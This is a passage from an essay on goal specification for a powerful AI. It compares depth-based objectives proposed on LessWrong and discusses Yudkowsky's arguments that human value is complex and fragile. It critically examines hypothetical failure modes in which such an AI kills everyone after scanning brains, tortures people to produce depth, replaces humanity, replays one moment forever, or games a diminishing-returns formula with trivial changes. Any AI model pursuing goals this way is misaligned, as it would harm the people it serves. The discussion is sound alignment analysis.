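*Proposal*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests a way to make depth depend on people. Its author wanted a goal that would stop an all-powerful machine from ending human history. Let $u$ be a description of the universe at some future time and $h$ a description of humanity now, including its DNA, brains and culture. $D(u)$ is the depth of that future, and $D(u|h)$ is its depth for a computer that already has $h$. If the future develops from human history, having $h$ should save the computer a lot of work.

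The author first proposed maximising $D(u|h)/D(u)$, but realised while replying to comments that the formula was wrong. A second post, *Depth-based supercontroller objectives, take 2*, proposes maximising $D(u) - D(u|h)$, the number of steps that $h$ saves. We can compare the formulas with some invented numbers, supposing that humanity's own depth is 80:

| Future | $D(u)$ | $D(u\mid h)$ | First formula | Second formula |
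|---|---|---|---|---|
| People carry on | 100 | 20 | 0.2 | 80 |
| Alien crystal machines replace people | 100 | 100 | 1 | 0 |
| People are dead, but a hard drive describes them | 80 | 0 | 0 | 80 |

The first formula ranks the alien machines higher, which is the outcome it was meant to prevent. This is a striking mistake in a goal for an all-powerful machine, and it wasn't easy to spot even though the formula is short.

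The second formula gives people a higher score than the machines but the same score as the hard drive. The author accepts that knowing $h$ can save at most roughly as many steps as it would take to produce $h$. The highest possible score is therefore about 80, and an accurate record of humanity reaches it. The record may be the safer choice, since living people forget things and hard drives can have backups. A commenter on *Proposal* had raised this worry about the first version, asking why an AI wouldn't scan everyone's brain, lock up the data and kill everyone.

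Another reader thought that the second formula would lead an AI to scramble the description of humanity repeatedly and fill the universe with the result. The scrambled data would be hard to produce without $h$ and easier with it, but would contain nothing recognisably human. The author wasn't convinced, partly because copying the same result everywhere would limit the universe's depth. By the reasoning above, though, extra depth wouldn't raise the score.

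Neither formula refers to how anyone feels. A commenter pointed out that *Proposal* gives no reason to think it would be worse for him to stub his toe than not to. The author answered that the aim was only to keep humanity in existence, which stubbed toes don't threaten. That is a reasonable limit, but the same commenter also raised the worse possibility that people might produce the most depth when pain makes them think frantically, in which case the AI would create many people and torture them.

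We don't know whether pain has this effect, but the definition of depth doesn't exclude it. A long computation can contain suffering at every step. Evolution, Bennett's main example of a process that creates depth, worked partly through animals starving and eating one another for hundreds of millions of years.

### Three claims about simplicity

Arguments about whether simplicity or complexity is good often run together three different claims:

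1. The formula for valence is short.
2. Pleasant experiences are themselves simple.
3. A short statement could cover everything worth wanting.

A short formula can pick out complicated things, as "the longest novel in the library" does. Barrett thinks that experiences become more pleasant as they become more differentiated. If he is right, the formula for pleasantness might be as short as "count the distinctions", even though the most pleasant experiences would be very complex. Conversely, pleasant experiences could all be simple, but specifying which simple experiences are pleasant could require a long list rather than a short formula. Johnson accepts the first two claims but no longer holds the hedonist view that would lead him from them to the third.

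In *Complexity of value*, Yudkowsky denies the third claim. He argues that if an AI had to do the right thing without learning anything more from people, its goals would have to contain a lot of information. He starts from the philosopher William Frankena's list of things people value for their own sake, which includes pleasure, knowledge, beauty, friendship, justice, freedom, adventure and a good reputation.

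A hedonist might say that the other items matter only because they make people happy. Yudkowsky replies that this looks plausible only for small changes. A weak AI with the goal of making people happier might give them more freedom, because freedom usually helps. A powerful one could do better by making many brains and setting them to maximum happiness. If we think something would then be missing, we value freedom for more than the happiness it brings. This is a good test of what people value, but a hedonist can accept that most people value more than happiness and still think they are mistaken.

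He also imagines trying to explain "worthwhile happiness" to an AI. It first offers a universe full of tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. When we reject this, it offers a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, and then a person in a perfect simulation. We have to explain that we want people's beliefs to be true and their friends to be real, and the AI asks what makes a friendship good.

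A correct formula for valence would help us judge the first of these offers, because it could show whether the little programs feel anything pleasant. It wouldn't help with the simulation, where the person may feel wonderful. The long explanation is mostly about what makes happiness worthwhile, so it could be necessary even if pleasure had a one-line definition and every pleasant experience were as simple as a musical octave. The thesis therefore conflicts with the symmetry theory only if we also assume that nothing but pleasure matters, because the formula for pleasure would then be a short statement of everything worth wanting.

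Yudkowsky also argues more generally that our values won't reduce to a simple principle. Hardly any long strings compress well, so he expects clever attempts to compress human values, such as Schmidhuber's compression progress, to fail. But this argument assumes that our values resemble a typical string. The motions of the planets once seemed to need a long description, until Newton found a short one. The varied list of things people value is better evidence, because it is about human values in particular.

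Even a goal that can be stated briefly can be hard to specify for an AI. In a comment on Arbital's *Complexity of value*, one reader says that even if people only wanted as much diamond as possible, they still wouldn't be ready to commit to an exact specification. The only exception the reader could think of was a view on which we should maximise complexity, but the problems with noise and depth suggest that complexity is hard to specify too.

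### Variety and repetition

Taylor's preference for interestingness might also be a view about experience. In a discussion of her review, one commenter suggested that the quality of an experience has several dimensions, including diversity, novelty and curiosity, and that the word "valence" encourages people to reduce them to a single number. An AI choosing between futures would still need to weigh these dimensions against one another. But this would produce an overall ranking rather than a measure of pleasantness, so a perfect formula for valence would supply only part of what the ranking requires.

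One reply is that variety and novelty matter only because of how they make us feel. The same dinner every night is worse than a varied menu because we get tired of it. If a harmless drug made the hundredth dinner as delicious as the first, there would be nothing wrong with having it again. This seems right about dinner, but it is harder to accept about a whole life or about everything that will ever happen.

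Yudkowsky imagines a mind that has almost all human values but lacks our aversion to repetition. It finds one excellent experience and replays it forever. He thinks that leaving out this one value would lose nearly everything worth having. The example also supports his claim that value is fragile, so an AI with 95 per cent of the right specification might achieve none of the value.

The repetition follows from adding up moments. If $v(x_i)$ is the value of moment $x_i$, and the AI maximises

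$$v(x_1) + v(x_2) + \dots + v(x_n),$$

it does best by finding the moment with the highest value and using it every time. It makes no difference whether $v$ measures symmetry, pleasure or depth. The AI would explore only for as long as it expected to find something better. Nor would it have to get bored, since human boredom is a particular product of evolution and not something every intelligent mind must have.

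A hedonist can defend this future the same way they would defend the universe of identical blissful minds. If each replay starts without any memory of the others, novelty can't make it more pleasant. Some people hold a similar view about populations and, as a commenter on *Depth-based supercontroller objectives, take 2* mentions, think the best outcome would be a universe filled with huge numbers of tiny happy beings.

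Anyone who agrees with Yudkowsky needs a measure that applies to the whole future, and depth has an advantage here. Bennett observes that one bacterium is much more complex than none, but a bottle full of its descendants is only slightly more complex than one. Similarly, a billion copies of a wonderful afternoon would have little more depth than one. Maximizing symmetry would instead favor repetition, since a future of identical moments is far more symmetrical than a varied one.

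We could also keep the sum and reduce the value of repeats. If an afternoon is worth 10 the first time and each repeat is worth half as much as the time before, the total can never exceed 20. The AI would then look for different afternoons, but it might only change the colour of the curtains. To prevent this, we would have to specify which differences matter. People think a new friend matters more than new curtains, and it is far from obvious that a short formula could explain why.
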